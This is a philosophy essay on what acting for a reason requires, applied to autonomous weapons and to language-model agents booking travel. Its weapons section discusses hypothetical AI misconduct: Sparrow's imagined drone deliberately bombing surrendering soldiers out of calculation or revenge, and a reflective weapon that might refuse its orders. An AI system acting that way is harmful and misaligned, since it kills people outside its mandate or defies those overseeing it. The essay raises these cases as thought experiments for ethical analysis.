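Christine Korsgaard thinks that a desire and a belief are not enough for acting for a reason, because they might move someone in a way that has nothing to do with reason. She borrows an example from Nagel, in which conditioning has left a man with the habit of putting a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. We could condition someone to do the sensible thing instead, but Korsgaard says that this would not make the person any more rational. She therefore requires people to recognise something as a reason and to be moved by this recognition. McAninch (2015), in *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, calls this the guidance condition and discusses a regress that Peter Railton and others have found in it. Applied to Ana, the regress goes as follows:

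1. Ana wants to comfort her aunt and believes that a visit will do so. If this desire and belief merely caused her to go, she might have been conditioned to go, and would not be acting for a reason.
2. So she must also recognise that they give her a reason, and this recognition must move her.
3. But her upbringing could have conditioned her to recognise reasons of this kind, just as it could have conditioned her to make visits. The recognition may simply happen to her.
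4. If being caused to go was not enough in step 1, being caused to recognise a reason is not enough here. Ana must recognise a reason for her recognition, and that must move her.
5. The same goes for the new recognition, and for the next. Ana could never act for a reason, because she would first have to complete an infinite series.

Lewis Carroll described a similar problem about inference in 1895. Achilles shows the Tortoise two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It follows that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write this down as a third premise, but still asks why he should accept the conclusion. Achilles then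 needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end.

The taking condition gets its name from Paul Boghossian's claim about inference. Hlobil reports in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* that, for Boghossian, people infer a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it and draw it "because of that fact". This distinguishes inferring that it has rained from having the thought of rain pop into one's head at the sight of a wet street. But it also seems to bring back the Tortoise's regress. As *Inference without Regress* states the difficulty, whatever someone knows in judging that the premises support the conclusion would seem to be part of the support, and so to require a further piece of knowledge.

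One response to Carroll's regress is that taking the premises to support the conclusion is not another premise. Silverstein points out that the regress starts only because the Tortoise treats the rule of inference as a premise, and that a belief in the rule might instead be a background condition for applying it. Defenders then have to explain what such a belief does. *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* (2022) tries to avoid the regress while still holding that the reasoner represents the premises as supporting the conclusion. *Inference without Regress* argues that people who understand the premises and conclusion well enough simply see that the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, and thereby believe the conclusion.

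Others would drop Boghossian's condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that processes outside the person's awareness could not meet it, and concludes that we should give it up. Hlobil also gives it up, but wants a theory of inference to explain why some combinations of thoughts are absurd. It is very odd to say, "The street is wet, so it has rained, but the wet street is no evidence of rain." This resembles G. E. Moore's paradox, the oddness of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Setiya's man says something similar about his reason for running, but his remark sounds less absurd, perhaps because people are more used to failing to do what they think they should than to failing to believe what they think the evidence shows.

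Treating the belief as a background condition may answer Carroll, but it does not answer Railton, because conditioning could produce a background belief as easily as any other. Korsgaard's own answer is that some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, are constitutive of action, meaning that anyone who acts at all is following them. Ana would recognise her reason by following such a principle, and would need no further reason to follow it. McAninch replies with a dilemma. If following the principle requires Ana to recognise it as giving her a reason, the regress continues. If she can follow it without such recognition and still be active, she could presumably also be active in acting for a reason without recognising it as one, and Korsgaard would lose her argument for the guidance condition.

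The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who adopts the condition to ensure that people are active rather than conditioned. It is less of a problem for Singh, who requires Ana's representation to make her action intelligible but doesn't require her to have reached it by a further act of reasoning. Even if Ana got her view of what counts in favour of hospital visits entirely from her mother, her action can still make sense to her when she gets on the bus.

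McAninch would replace the guidance condition with a condition on when people are answerable for what they do. In one example, Robert keeps putting off an appointment with his doctor. He says he is busy, but he is afraid of hearing that he has cancer, though he never thinks of this fear. When his spouse points it out, he sees that it is a poor reason and books the appointment. McAninch counts the fear as Robert's reason all along. Robert was answerable for acting on it because he could disown it, and disowning it changed what he did. Frank has the same fear and also disowns it, but he still cannot go. He too acts for this reason, but it is not fair to demand that he answer for avoiding the doctor.

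A defender of the taking condition could respond that Robert did see the bad news as something to avoid, even if he never admitted it. The example therefore shows more clearly that people may not be conscious of their reasons than that they can act without seeing anything as a reason.

### Treating something as a reason without representing it as one

In 2019 Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan proposed a compromise, mainly about the reasons for which people believe things. They hold that people must treat their motivating reasons as normative reasons, but that treating something as a reason consists in having certain dispositions, not in representing anything. Suppose Ana would stay at home if she heard that her aunt was asleep, would phone if the buses stopped, and would stay longer if her aunt seemed low. On this kind of view, such dispositions could amount to treating her aunt's comfort as a reason,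 and the toddler can have similar dispositions about biscuits.

Müller objects that this distorts what it is to respond to a reason, which he compares to answering a question. A parrot can learn to squawk "four" whenever it hears "two plus two", but it isn't answering anyone, because it does not grasp that a question calls for an answer. Similarly, people who act for a reason must have some sense of the situation as calling for what they do, although they need not reflect on it. Dispositions that merely produce the right behaviour do not include this sense.

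Many people would share this intuition about the parrot. Lord and Sylvan could reply that the parrot also lacks most of the relevant dispositions. It would squawk "four" even if the speaker were rehearsing a play, and it would not correct itself if someone showed it that the answer was wrong. The more of these dispositions we imagine the parrot having, the less obvious it is that anything is missing.

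Müller proposes that the missing element is implicit cognition, a real mental state that creatures can have even if they cannot form the corresponding belief. He compares it to knowledge of a language, since speakers can understand sentences correctly without being able to state the rules they rely on. If a single state explained why the toddler's dispositions occur together, that would be some reason to believe in it. Without such evidence, it is hard to distinguish Müller's implicit state from the dispositions he thinks are not enough.

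### Responding to a reason under another description

J. David Velleman accepts that Ana must respond to the justifying force of her reason, but denies that she must think of it as justifying force. Lois Lane can think about Superman without thinking of him as Superman, as she does when she thinks about Clark Kent. Likewise, Ana could respond to what makes her aunt's comfort a reason while thinking of it in other terms. Velleman suggests that she responds to the explanatory relevance of her aunt's comfort, seeing that it would make sense of her going.

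Silverstein likes this strategy but argues that it commits Velleman to a reductive theory of normative reasons, on which being a reason is identical to something we can describe without words like "reason" or "ought". Lois's thoughts about Clark Kent are about Superman only because the two are the same man. Similarly, when Ana grasps how her aunt's comfort would explain the visit, she grasps its justifying force only if explanatory relevance and justifying force are the same property. If they were different properties that always occurred together, Ana could respond to one and not the other. Velleman has said, however, that he does not want to offer a reductive theory.

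Hussain (2004) had already challenged Velleman on this in *The Guise of a Reason*. A feature may make something a reason without being the same as its being a reason. So even if explanatory relevance is what makes Ana's consideration a reason, she might notice that it is explanatorily relevant without noticing that it is a reason. Hussain also finds it hard to see how the two concepts could be the same, since someone can grant that the danger explains why the man ran and still ask whether it was a reason to run. A reductionist can reply that Lois may also ask whether Clark Kent is Superman, even though he is. But Hussain doubts that this helps, because awareness of a feature under a description that leaves out justification doesn't seem to be awareness that it justifies anything.

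Silverstein concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that people sometimes act for reasons without representing them as reasons, that acting for a reason requires responding to its normative force, and that normative force is irreducible. He keeps the first two and rejects the third. His evidence for the first is that he can know what he has most reason to do and still deliberate about whether to do it. This experience is familiar, but it is consistent with Singh's view. A student who knows she has most reason to revise may still wonder whether to go to the pub, and she presumably sees something in favour of going.

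### Settling a question

The student has answered the question of what she has most reason to do, but not the question of whether to go to the pub. Hieronymi's account centers on the second question. On her view, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, and reasons for an action bear on the question of whether to do it. Someone acts for a reason by taking certain considerations to settle that question, thereby intending to act, and then carrying out the intention.

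Suppose Erin leaves a room because she thinks the meeting is over. If she is wrong, the end of the meeting cannot explain her leaving, because it did not happen. She leaves because she takes the end of the meeting to settle whether to leave. Nagel worries that if desires and beliefs merely cause our actions, "we don't really act for reasons at all". Hieronymi thinks this explanation of Erin's leaving answers that worry, because it includes her treating something as a reason.

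Erin does not need a further belief about reasons. Hieronymi says that taking a consideration to settle the question is treating it as a conclusive reason, rather than believing that it is one. Erin thinks about the meeting and whether to leave, and need not ask whether the end of the meeting counts in favour of leaving. Hieronymi can naturally describe Setiya's man as letting the danger settle whether to run while believing that it should not. The account also avoids Carroll's regress, provided that treating something as conclusive does not require judging that it is conclusive.

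Hieronymi admits that she has not explained what this treating consists in, and she offers her account as a form that more ambitious theories could fill in. A defender of the desire-belief model might say that Erin treats the end of the meeting as settling the matter when a desire to go home and a belief that she is free to go cause her to intend to leave. Hieronymi claims that her account rules out deviant causal chains, because the links between settling the question, intending and acting are too tight. Davidson's climber, for instance, never settled the question of whether to let go of the rope. That is surely right, but we would still like to know what would have had to be different in his mind for him to have settled it.

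## The argument about autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2024

Philosophers first applied the two models of acting for a reason to machines in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argued that armies have a moral reason not to deploy autonomous weapons, because such weapons cannot act for a reason on either model.

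In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Dombrovszki (2021) points out in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Phalanx gun on American and British warships can already do this, although a human supervisor can veto its choices. Purves and colleagues were thinking of later weapons with sophisticated but narrow abilities. Such a weapon's choice of target might baffle its builders, but it could not play chess or hold a conversation.

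### The argument in steps

Purves and colleagues made two objections to these weapons. One was that no set of rules can capture moral judgment, so nobody could program a weapon to exercise it. They intended the other to hold even if weapons one day made moral decisions as well as people do. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death, including whom to kill in war, should do so for the right reasons.
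2. Only something that can act for reasons can decide for the right reasons.
3. Acting for a reason requires either a desire and a belief that cause the action, or taking some consideration as a reason for it.
4. An autonomous weapon cannot have desires and beliefs, and it cannot take anything as a reason.
5. So an autonomous weapon cannot decide whom to kill for the right reasons.
6. So there is a moral reason not to deploy weapons that decide whom to kill.

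The reason in step 6 is always present, but other considerations can outweigh it, so the argument does not justify a ban on its own. For example, autonomous weapons might make far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins explain in a later article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that machines could avoid many empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and many practical ones, such as missing a target through tiredness, without being any better at moral judgment.

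Premise 1 extends an old rule from just war theory, the body of principles about when states may fight and how. The rule requires a state going to war to have the right intention as well as a just cause. Purves and colleagues think that individual soldiers must also act for the right reasons when they kill, and they cite Augustine and Nagel in support. They borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, in which giving Mary flowers is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous. A soldier's own reasons can matter even though he kills on behalf of the state. A police officer also acts for the state, and we still judge what she does partly by her intentions.

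The step from 5 to 6 needs the further premise that people should not hand over decisions about life and death to something that cannot make them for the right reasons. It needs this because something that cannot act for reasons cannot break a rule about which reasons to act for, so if anyone does wrong, it is the people who deploy the weapon.

### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Purves and colleagues support this principle with two imaginary soldiers. Both fight for a country with a just cause, attack only legitimate targets and use no more force than the rules allow. The racist soldier kills because he hates the enemy's race. The sociopathic soldier hates nobody and takes no pleasure in killing, but he does not take the fact that an act would harm someone as a reason against it. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers.

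Most people would not want their country to send either man to war. According to the argument, if it is wrong to deploy the sociopath, it is also wrong to deploy an autonomous weapon, because neither can act for moral reasons.

The argument depends mostly on the example of the sociopath. The racist soldier shows at most that it is bad to kill for the wrong reasons, and a weapon that cannot act for reasons cannot act for wrong ones. But unlike the weapon, the sociopath does act for reasons. He wants to follow orders and believes that he will do so by shooting this man, which is enough on the desire-belief model. He does not act for any moral reason, though, and this could help the argument. If a machine turned out to have desires and beliefs, premise 4 would be false, but the machine might still be no better than the sociopath, so step 5 could still be true.

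Our unease about the sociopath is harder to explain. We are told that he keeps to the rules, but in real life we would worry that he might break them when nobody was watching, and about what he would do after the war. Someone who feels uneasy for these reasons need not object to a weapon that reliably keeps to the rules and stays in a warehouse in peacetime. The case supports the argument only if we still feel uneasy once we really believe that he will never do anything he shouldn't.

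One could also reply that armies already include some sociopaths, because screening them out is difficult. Purves and colleagues accept this, but distinguish foreseeing that a few will get in from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. Deploying autonomous weapons would likewise be a policy. Similarly, they argue, a state that deliberately sends racist soldiers to war seems worse than one that fails to notice a racist in its ranks.

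### Whether machines lack both

Purves and colleagues cite Scanlon and Schroeder to argue that machines cannot take anything as a reason. On their reading, Scanlon holds that taking something as a reason is basically having a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason, while Schroeder holds that it requires some attitude of holding a consideration before one's mind. They say AI can have neither attitude.

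Neither account supports this conclusion by itself. Scanlon does not require judgments about reasons to be conscious. These weapons might well lack such judgments, because all they do is pick out targets, but that would be due to their design. An argument that no weapon could make such judgments would also need the premise that no machine can have beliefs.

Their reading of Schroeder relies on his remark that people find themselves thinking about salient considerations. But his full definition describes a disposition, not an episode of thinking. The disposition does have to make considerations salient when the occasion arises, and the definition seems to allow two readings of "salient". If a consideration is salient only when it enters conscious experience, an unconscious machine has no desires in Schroeder's sense. If a consideration is salient whenever it gets more attention than others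 and has more effect on what happens next, such a machine might have them.

Schlosser's account, which they do not cite, would give them a shorter argument, because a weapon that cannot hold a conversation is not disposed to give reasons for what it does, whether or not it is conscious. But this argument would fail once someone built a weapon that could talk about what it was doing, so it cannot establish an objection that holds however much the technology improves.

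On the desire-belief model, the case against machines depends on what desires and beliefs are. Skerker and colleagues say that these states "likely require some kind of phenomenal consciousness", meaning that there is something it is like to be the creature that has them. This is not obvious, since even in a dreamless sleep Ana still believes that the bus stops at the hospital. A defender can reply that only a creature that is sometimes conscious can have beliefs, but this needs an argument, because Davidson's definition of a primary reason does not mention consciousness. Skerker and colleagues also write that even the most optimistic researchers think it would take decades to reproduce this capacity in a machine, if it is possible at all, which is weaker than the claim that machines can never have it.

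So the premise depends on contested arguments in the philosophy of mind. Purves and colleagues mention writers who expect machines to reproduce the human mind one day, but call them a small minority and say that many philosophers think there are conclusive counterexamples to their view. They cite John Searle, who argued that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols, which mean nothing to it. Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) begins with a passage in which Searle also says that an artefact could think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the human brain. If Searle is right, a weapon cannot have beliefs just by running software, but it may still be possible to manufacture one that has them.

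Gudmunsen thinks that many artificial systems already have intentional states, meaning states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are. He compares these systems to groups. On a common view, a group can have beliefs and aims without being conscious, as long as it has states that play the right role and that others can suitably interpret as beliefs and aims. He also argues that moral agents need not be conscious, because people competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious.

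Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that no artificial system yet meets both conditions. His view would therefore undermine premise 4 but leave today's machines in much the same position as the sociopath.

### Sparrow's bomber

Purves and colleagues were disagreeing with Sparrow, an earlier critic of autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow expected the actions of future weapons to be "based on reasons" that would respond to the machine's own "desires", "beliefs" and "values". He put the last three terms in inverted commas himself, which suggests he did not mean them in quite the ordinary sense.

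Sparrow imagined an aircraft with no pilot that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has made no error about who they are or what they want. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten the soldiers looking on, or to avenge other robots. He argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for the killing. The aircraft is too independent for its programmers or its commander to be responsible, and it is hard to see how a machine could be. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death.

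Sparrow's objection therefore requires the weapon to be independent enough that its actions no longer belong to the people who sent it, and he describes this independence as acting on reasons of its own. The objection from Purves and colleagues requires the weapon to have no reasons at all. If the bomber really kills prisoners out of revenge, it acts for bad reasons, so it resembles the racist soldier more than the sociopath.

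But the calculation about the cost of guarding prisoners may not be the bomber's own reason for attacking. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) points out that a machine's programming and surroundings supply explanatory reasons for what it does, and asks whether it can also have motivating reasons. If the bomber calculates that guarding prisoners will cost more than a certain amount, and a line of its program then releases the bombs, the calculation explains the attack. It doesn't yet show that the bomber took the cost to count in favour of attacking. On the desire-belief model, we would ask instead whether the program amounts to a desire to save money or soldiers, which is similar to the question raised by Quinn's example of the radio man.

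The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that weapons will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones will have to interpret blame and respond to it properly. A weapon that stopped firing near schools after people blamed it for an attack would at least respond to criticism. But we could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it had learned to take the children's safety as a reason or whether blame had only changed its settings.

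### Driverless cars and landmines

If premise 1 covers every decision about life and death, it seems to cover the decisions of driverless cars. A car may have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and driving its passengers into a wall, and, like a weapon, it cannot act for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues did not want to condemn such cars, which many people expect to save lives.

They answered that people build driverless cars to make travel safer, not to kill, and that a car would only rarely have to make a lethal decision, whereas a weapon would make them all the time. Dombrovszki replies that a country fighting a just war also uses its weapons to protect people, so its purpose is good too. He adds that we should compare only accidental killings of civilians, since enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, and that we would need to know how many lethal decisions are too many.

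The reply about civilians misses the point, because the victims of the racist and the sociopath are also legitimate targets. The question is whether it matters why someone kills them. But Dombrovszki is right that neither answer draws a sharp line. If it is wrong to let a machine make a decision of this kind, it should be somewhat wrong even when the decision is rare. Purves and colleagues more or less accept this. They say they are not ultimately worried if the argument counts against driverless cars, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet the standard for making such decisions.

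An ordinary landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, while a more advanced one might spare civilians. Even more strangely, the argument gives us a reason against only the advanced mine, because only that mine chooses whom to kill. Purves and colleagues concede this but reply that the advanced mine could still be the better weapon overall, since it would kill fewer people who are not legitimate targets.

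The mine example also shows a tension between premises 1 and 4. Premise 1 applies to the advanced mine only if it chooses its victims in a way that the ordinary mine does not. But if premise 4 is true, it does not choose them for any reason. A defender of the argument then has to explain why the mine's sorting of people is a decision that should have been made for the right reasons, and not just a more complicated trigger.

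### No reasons or bad reasons

Soldiers sometimes kill for the wrong reasons, such as hatred or revenge for a friend, and it is hard to know how often. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that it is morally better to deploy weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. He thinks that if we consider only reasons for acting, we should prefer human troops only if they are ideal. Even then, the weapons might be preferable because they would preserve human life.

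Whether this is right depends on how bad it is to kill for a wrong reason compared with killing for no reason. Suppose ordinary troops kill a hundred enemy soldiers, ninety for the right reasons and ten from hatred, and autonomous weapons would have killed the same hundred for no reason. If premise 1 is a requirement that each killing either meets or fails to meet, the troops meet it ninety times and the weapons never do. Young is right only if the ten killings from hatred matter more than the ninety done for the right reasons. This is plausible if killing from hatred wrongs the victim in a way that killing for no reason does not. It is less plausible if, as the case of the sociopath suggests, the absence of moral reasons is itself a serious wrong.

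Skerker and colleagues grant that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers acted from evil motives, they say, a concern about wrong reasons would lead us to welcome weapons without such motives. They therefore offer a different argument, which depends on whether the killer can act for moral reasons rather than whether the killer does.

On their view, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by soldiers on the other, but they can give it up only to someone who has duties in return and can understand the value of a human life. Similarly, an executive cannot hand over her part in a negotiation to her seven-year-old daughter. An autonomous weapon has no projects and no sense that it will die, so they think it cannot understand what a life is worth to the person living it. They conclude that soldiers have not given up their right not to be attacked by such a weapon,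 and that a commander who sends it against them wrongs them.

This avoids the difficulty about soldiers' motives but gives up part of the original argument. The racist soldier may be able to act for moral reasons even though he kills from hatred. If only that ability matters, his victims have given up their right not to be attacked by him, and he does not violate it as long as he keeps to the rules. The sociopath cannot act for moral reasons at all, so the new argument separates two cases that the old one treated alike. The new argument also still needs something like premise 4, since a machine that could recognise moral reasons might be able to have duties.

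Skerker and colleagues argue that a weapon with no moral understanding could follow the rules of war as well as people do by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes. This answers a possible objection that any weapon able to follow those rules must already be a moral agent, because it would have to weigh civilian lives against military gains.

### The commander's reasons

Perhaps an autonomous weapon, like a bullet, doesn't need reasons of its own. Dombrovszki argues along these lines that, because commanders carry the responsibility in an army, it may be enough for them to give their orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want weapons without emotions so that they will follow orders, which makes the likeness to the sociopath a deliberate part of the design. This explains why armies might want such weapons, but not why it would be right to use them.

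In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard rejects both the 2015 argument and Sparrow's. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thinks that an autonomous weapon makes no genuine decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it. The designers are then responsible for the deaths it causes, and presumably their reasons are the ones that matter. Skerker and colleagues object that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons against them, not with the people who design those weapons. Otherwise it might be permissible to kill an elderly engineer because he helped design an aircraft thirty years ago.

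That reply does not affect commanders, who do use the weapons. But Skerker and colleagues also deny that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon counts as targeting the people it kills. By contrast, an officer who fires a missile from a submarine hundreds of miles away has still decided what to hit. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) treats the question of who does the killing as crucial to his later argument that these weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. The strongest form of that argument requires the robot to be the killer. If the robot is only its commander's means of killing, Sparrow thinks the objection depends on conventions about what respect requires.

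Davidson's account gives some support to the proposal. Suppose a commander wants to stop an attack on a village and believes a weapon will do so by killing the advancing armed men. She does not know which men it will kill. But Davidson holds that desires are directed at kinds of action, so her reason could cover the killing of any advancing armed man, including men she has never seen.

The commander's reason covers less of what the weapon does if it selects targets in a way she did not foresee. Suppose it has learned to fire at a certain kind of truck, and one such truck happens to be carrying the attackers. The attack stops, as she wanted, but not in the way she planned, as in Davidson's case of the gunman and the pigs. So the proposal works best for weapons whose choices commanders can predict, whereas Purves and colleagues were writing about weapons whose choices even their makers might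 not understand.

In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) calls an autonomous weapon "an object of its operator's will" because it can act only within limits that people have set. He concludes that those people remain responsible for what it does. But machine learning makes the weapon's choices harder to control or predict, so people become answerable for decisions they could neither foresee nor prevent. Bellaby considers this a reason not to use such weapons.

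The sociopathic soldier is also a problem for the proposal. He obeys every order, and his commander may have excellent reasons for each one. If it is still wrong to send him, a commander's good reasons are not enough. Someone who accepts the proposal should probably say that there is nothing wrong with sending a sociopath who is certain to obey good orders, or explain why a person needs moral reasons of his own when a weapon doesn't. One explanation is that we expect people to care about those they kill, so the sociopath fails in a way that no weapon can. If so, comparing weapons to him is a poor way to show what is wrong with using them.

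A commander may also have bad reasons. Young considers whether a weapon's behaviour might directly express its commander's reasons for deploying it, but denies that this would justify preferring human troops, even ideal ones.

In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) calls the argument unsound and presents its conclusion as the claim that deploying these weapons is impermissible. But steps 1 to 6 establish at most a reason against deploying them, which something else might outweigh, so showing that deployment is sometimes permissible would not refute the argument. A critic has to show that the reason does not exist. The premises most likely to be false are premise 4 and the unstated principle about handing over decisions.

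### Conscious weapons

If machines cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious, one solution would be to build conscious ones. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that machines without consciousness would lack capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. Machines with richer minds might have these capacities, but they might also have moral standing, meaning that what happened to them would matter for their own sake. It would then be questionable to create them to follow our orders.

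The second possibility is a particular problem for weapons. If a machine could take an enemy's suffering as a reason to hold its fire, it might be wrong to build it and send it into battle. The machine might also refuse to go. Bellaby thinks that a machine able to reflect on its instructions could disagree with them, which would make it too unpredictable to be useful as a weapon.

The dilemma is less troubling if a machine can act for moral reasons without being conscious, which Gudmunsen thinks is possible in principle. If moral standing requires consciousness, such a machine might meet the demand for right reasons without having any welfare of its own. But a defender of the 2015 argument can ask whether a machine that has never felt anything could take someone's suffering as a reason, or would only be disposed to act as if it did.

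## Whether language models have the beliefs and desires the first model requires

Purves and colleagues denied in 2015 that machines have the desires and beliefs the desire-belief model requires, but they were thinking of weapons that could not hold a conversation. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Companies use language models to build chatbots. They also build agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose steps, such as searching a website or making a payment, and then carry them out. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons. For example, we ask a question because we want to know something and believe that our hearer may know it. Frankish asks whether chatbots genuinely converse or only produce text mechanically.

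Suppose Tom has to sign a contract in Leeds by ten in the morning, and asks a language-model agent to arrange his journey. The agent finds that the 6.40 arrives at 9.15 and the 8.05 at 10.25, and it books the 6.40. If Tom's secretary had done this, she would have had a primary reason, made up of a pro attitude towards getting Tom to Leeds by ten and a belief that booking the 6.40 would get him there in time. Whether the agent has a primary reason depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire, and philosophers apply very different standards.

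### A web of beliefs

Davidson set a high standard for having beliefs and desires. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discussed Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog barks up into the oak. Malcolm thought we could rightly say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson could hardly make sense of asking whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, although a person can easily have one of these beliefs without the other. He argued that a creature needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn, before it can have any belief about a tree. Desires and intentions need a similar background of beliefs.

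Davidson later applied this argument to computers. A computer can display the information that a flight leaves Turin for London at 8.30 on Tuesdays, but he denied that it knows this, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He also denied that a chess computer wants to win. A person who wants to win also wants other things that compete with winning, and the desire to win may weaken after many defeats.

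Tom's agent does much better than the flight computer. It can explain what a train is, where Leeds is and why a passenger on the 8.05 would miss the deadline. The question that made no sense for the dog also makes sense for the agent. Suppose Tom's sister takes the 6.40. The agent can say when the 6.40 arrives and, if Tom asks when his sister's train arrives, say that it doesn't know which train she takes.

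The agent's desires are more doubtful. It may weigh the fare against the arrival time, so it has something like competing aims. But repeated cancellations would not make it tired of booking trains, at least if each request starts a new conversation with no record of the others.

### Surprise and language

Davidson also argued that only creatures with language can think, because a creature must have the concept of a belief to have beliefs, and must have language to have that concept. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig (2011) takes him to mean that the capacity to speak a language and interpret other speakers is necessary and sufficient for having propositional attitudes.

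The first step depends on surprise. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thought that the man, besides losing his belief, comes to believe that it was false. To do this he must have the idea of a belief and of a world that may not match it, which a creature doesn't need in order to be merely startled.

For the second step, Davidson offered only an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could not tell how far away an object was, but someone free to move could work out the distance by sighting it from two places. Similarly, two speakers who respond to the same object and talk about it can get the idea of how the object is, as distinct from how it seems to either of them. Davidson admitted he did not know how to show that language is the only source of this idea. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, defends a more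 cautious reading, on which Davidson meant only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks.

Suppose the booking site rejects the 6.40 because of engineering work. The agent writes that it had wrongly assumed the line was open, corrects the arrival time it gave Tom and looks for a coach. Davidson thought the dog could not produce this sort of behaviour, and it would be good evidence of surprise if the agent's words meant to it what they mean to Tom. The dog had no language, and the question about the agent is whether it has one or only produces sentences that people understand.

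### Swampman and Turing's test

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman goes to his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson held that it has no thoughts. It cannot mean "house" by the sound "house", because it never learned the word from contact with houses. He added that an accidental or artificial object could still come to think, and that Swampman needs only time to acquire the right causal history.

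In 1990 Davidson applied this view to Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden computer and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. Good answers would show that someone who knew English was behind them, but that person might be the programmer. Davidson thought the interrogator could find out whether the computer itself means anything only by watching it deal with things that both of them can perceive.

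Even watching a computer for a short time may not be enough to tell whether it thinks. A programmer could fit a new computer with sensors and make it print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is near. Knowledge of dogs played some part in the computer's history, but Davidson thought this might not be the right part, since the computer had learned nothing from dogs. He saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not think, but it would need to have learned from causal contact with the world and to resemble a person enough for humans to interpret it.

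So Davidson would ask how the agent came to use the word "train" as it does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) offers a possible answer. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes a language model to acquire internal states related to cats. The model is then causally connected to cats, though less directly than someone who has seen one. The same holds for trains, and many newer models also process pictures.

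Davidson could answer that a causal chain also connects dogs to the computer that prints "That's a dog". But that computer's programmer decided what it would say about dogs, whereas nobody decided what a language model would say about the 6.40 to Leeds. The model learned how people use "train" from an enormous number of examples. Human readers also get most of their knowledge of distant places and times from texts. The harder objection is that a model trained only on text has not connected any of its words to things it has seen and handled, as human readers have.

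Emily Bender and Alexander Koller press this objection with the example of an extremely intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever seeing the islands. They say that when an islander describes a new catapult, the octopus cannot think about the catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion, but they point out that a clever enough octopus might form hypotheses about what sort of world produces such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

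The agent that books Tom's train has more contact with the world than the octopus does. It reads live timetables, its payment reserves a real seat, and Tom complains if the train is late. Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. One might object that the agent can't meet this condition, because the numbers that determine the model's behaviour no longer change after training. But models can learn from what appears in a conversation, as Goldstein and Levinstein reply. If Tom writes that the 6.40 has been an hour late all week, the agent can book the 5.55 instead.

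Davidson did not say exactly what kind of history a thinker must have. His standard counts strongly against attributing thought to a model that has only received text, but it allows that an agent might think if it has used its words in dealing with things and people and has learned from the results.

### Explaining the booking

According to interpretationism, a much more permissive view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use this view to explain how models could refer to new things. If a model invents a name for something nobody has mentioned before, it is hard to see how human writers could have given the name its meaning, but the model's own intentions could do so. They stress that interpretationism does not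 require consciousness and that very simple creatures can meet its standard.

On this view, the agent probably has a desire to get Tom to Leeds by ten and a belief that the 6.40 will do so. Ascribing these attitudes explains the booking and helps us predict what the agent would do in other cases. If Tom's deadline moved to noon, we would expect it to choose a later train so that he could sleep longer. If the 6.40 sold out, we would expect it to try the 5.55.

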